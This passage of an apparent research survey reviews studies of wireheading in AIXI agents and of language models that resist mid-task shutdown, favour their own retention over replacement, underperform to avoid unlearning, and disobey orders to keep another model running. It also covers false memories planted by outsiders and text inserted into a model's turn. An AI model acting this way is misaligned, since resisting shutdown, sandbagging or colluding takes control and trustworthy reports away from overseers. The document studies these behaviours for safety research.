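*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) studies versions of AIXI that can alter some of their own parts. Wireheading means tampering with these parts to get maximal reward without doing what the designers intended. The paper lists six targets: the reward signal, the function that computes it, the observations, the function that produces them, the agent's beliefs, and the rule that updates the beliefs.

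What an agent has reason to alter depends on what determines its reward. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its observations. If the reward comes from the observations, the agent can gain by altering either them or the function that produces them. An agent whose reward is based on its beliefs might edit those beliefs instead. A cleaning robot of this kind would gain nothing by blocking its view, but it might write into its memory that the room is clean.

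Majha and colleagues tested the first four kinds of tampering with the AIXIjs software, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. In each version, stepping on a special tile altered one part in the agent's favour. In all four, the agent consistently went to the tile when it planned far enough ahead, but sometimes missed it with shorter planning horizons. Tampering with beliefs remained a theoretical possibility.

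The experiments support Ring and Orseau's prediction that a reward-seeking agent will use a delusion box. They do not test the claim that such an agent then behaves like a survival agent, because no tile altered the program that chose the actions and nothing threatened to replace it.

### Language models in the same worlds

Language models learn from large amounts of text, so they enter a new world with knowledge and habits that the earlier learners lacked. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the grids as text. The prompts listed the possible moves but did not explain the rules or the dangers.

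In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden measure of performance, about the highest possible score. Its written reasoning showed that it did not resist interruption because it did not know what an interruption was. It took the letter marking the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into the cell, and concluded when it stopped moving that it had picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −45.9, close to the −50 that an agent gets for wandering through all 50 steps allowed in this test, so its score reflects its ability to find the goal more than its attitude to off switches.

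All four models scored between 43.8 and 47.9 in the whisky world, near the estimated maximum of 45. A good score does not show whether a model recognised the danger.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Researchers can also tell a language model outright that it is about to shut down. Thorstad calls a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive of this kind. Thirteen models were working through a list of mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

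OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when it was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

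Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar test to find out why models resist. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
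| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged its shutdown in all the other runs. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning always included completing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

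The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a strong drive to persist. Ring and Orseau's survival agent would resist shutdown both during and after the task, and would resist permanent replacement most of all. Gemini behaved more like their goal-seeking agent, which protects its code only until it reaches its goal. The OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs in each condition. But even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and the models may have suspected that the threat was not real.

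The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. A commenter on the post objected that a model that prevents its shutdown in order to finish a task is reasoning just as theorists have long predicted. The commenter added that clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning in one test, but operators cannot write an instruction for every harmful step that would help with some task. One of the researchers replied that a reason specific to this task is enough to explain the results, and that they are not evidence that training produced a general tendency toward self-preservation.

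The two explanations are compatible. The task gave the models a reason to continue, and the unclear instructions let them do so. The effects of these two influences cannot be separated using the clarified prompt, because it both changed the priority of the task and explained how to comply. Some earlier failures had been misunderstandings, in which the model stopped responding as a way to accept shutdown.

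Thorstad adds that the mathematics test involved no serious harm and covered only one kind of task, and that persistent resistance appeared mainly in one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from it. But the dependence on wording is a practical problem, because an operator may not know which wording is clear enough until a model has misread it. When Google DeepMind tried the clarified prompts from Schlatter's group, they worked less well than its own, although both were meant to settle the same question.

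### Replacement and retraining

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because training may have taught it to say no. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues gave 23 models the same decision in two roles. In one role, the model was a deployed system that a slightly better one might replace. In the other, it was the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model, given the same performance figures in both roles, favoured the old system in the first and the new one in the second.

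The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The reversals were most common when the new system was less than two percentage points better. In those cases, models cited switching costs or unproven reliability in the first role and dismissed the same concerns in the second. Changing the instructions given to two versions of Qwen3-30B had the following effects.

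| Added to the instructions | Reversals, standard version | Reversals, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, so only the last instruction shows a clear effect in that column. In the standard version, almost a third of the decisions still reversed after an explicit instruction to accept replacement.

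Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the systems as outsiders. These neutral judgements agreed much more with the models' choices as the replacement than with their choices as the deployed system, so the reversals were not just random. They could still be role-play, since a model that argues for whichever side it is given would produce the same pattern. A low rate is also ambiguous. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores, which looks more like deference than good judgement.

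Evidence about retraining is similarly hard to interpret. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models were told that accuracy above 50% would trigger unlearning, which removes abilities. This threat alone did not change their scores. Models did underperform when stronger prompts also ordered them to keep their accuracy low, and in 99.3% of the underperforming samples they reasoned about protecting themselves. The paper concludes that the models were not merely following instructions. But a model that consistently wanted to keep its abilities should have responded to the threat alone, and the stronger prompts may have suggested the reasoning as well as the behaviour.

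Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven disobeyed their instructions in order to keep the other model running. None of the three usual explanations easily accounts for this. A wish to persist concerns a model's own survival, pursuit of the task would have favoured the shutdown, and ambiguity in the instructions is not an obvious explanation either. The models may have picked up a reluctance to harm others from human writing, but the result does not establish this.

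Training can lead a model to argue for its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on examples that defended the model's continued operation by citing unfinished work and working relationships. The tendency carried over to 36 new scenarios. In one conversation that a judge rated 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued against replacement but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Ordinary training may have a similar but weaker effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback.

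A language model could argue for its survival simply because it learned from text in which others argued for theirs. In Ring and Orseau's theory, by contrast, an agent preserves itself because it calculates that survival brings more reward.

### Memories planted by outsiders

Many assistants now store notes about their users between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could use a document, web page or code repository to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The assistants stored such memories up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. A false memory could have no visible effect at first but still influence several later conversations.

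These figures measure how often assistants stored a false memory, not how often they acted on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tracked how planted information affected later behaviour, using 155 long tasks, each spanning several sessions. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, but the effects varied widely. An agent's vulnerability therefore depends partly on how its memory selects and retrieves information, not only on the language model.

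In these attacks, the outsider only supplies a misleading observation, and the agent writes the false memory itself. Orseau and Ring's test for forged histories would not detect the attack, because storing the memory was the agent's genuine response to what it read.

### Can a model recognise words it did not write?

In a closer parallel to the test, researchers insert text into a model's own side of a conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first found questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text in which the model seemed to prefer the opposite.

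When asked whether it had written everything itself, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions of text it hadn't written, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With the most effective prompts, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong. Differences in style mainly affected whether it noticed an insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to them.

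Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so, unlike Orseau and Ring's deterministic agent, they cannot be certain that they did not write a given text. They also rely on misleading clues. In longer programming tasks, Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim authorship of successful work than of failures, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. Other models' answers changed when the researchers removed hidden formatting marks left by the testing software.

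An experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests how a model can judge whether it wrote the opening of its answer. Llama-3.1-70B stores an intended topic before it answers, and can report that an opening was inserted if it does not match that topic. But when researchers altered the stored topic after a genuine answer, the model wrongly reported that the opening had been inserted. An intruder who can alter the stored topic can therefore make the model reject its own work.

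A model may also react to interference without identifying it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word each time one of 19 models wrote it. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model produced "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to "Canberra". After the substitutions, all 19 models produced words that were less predictable according to their own probabilities. Between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been replaced. Some replies attributed the odd word to a typing error or to the user, and one described it as an attempt to be playful. The models were relatively small and ran with default settings, so larger ones might do better. Someone monitoring these models' probabilities might still detect tampering that the replies don't mention.
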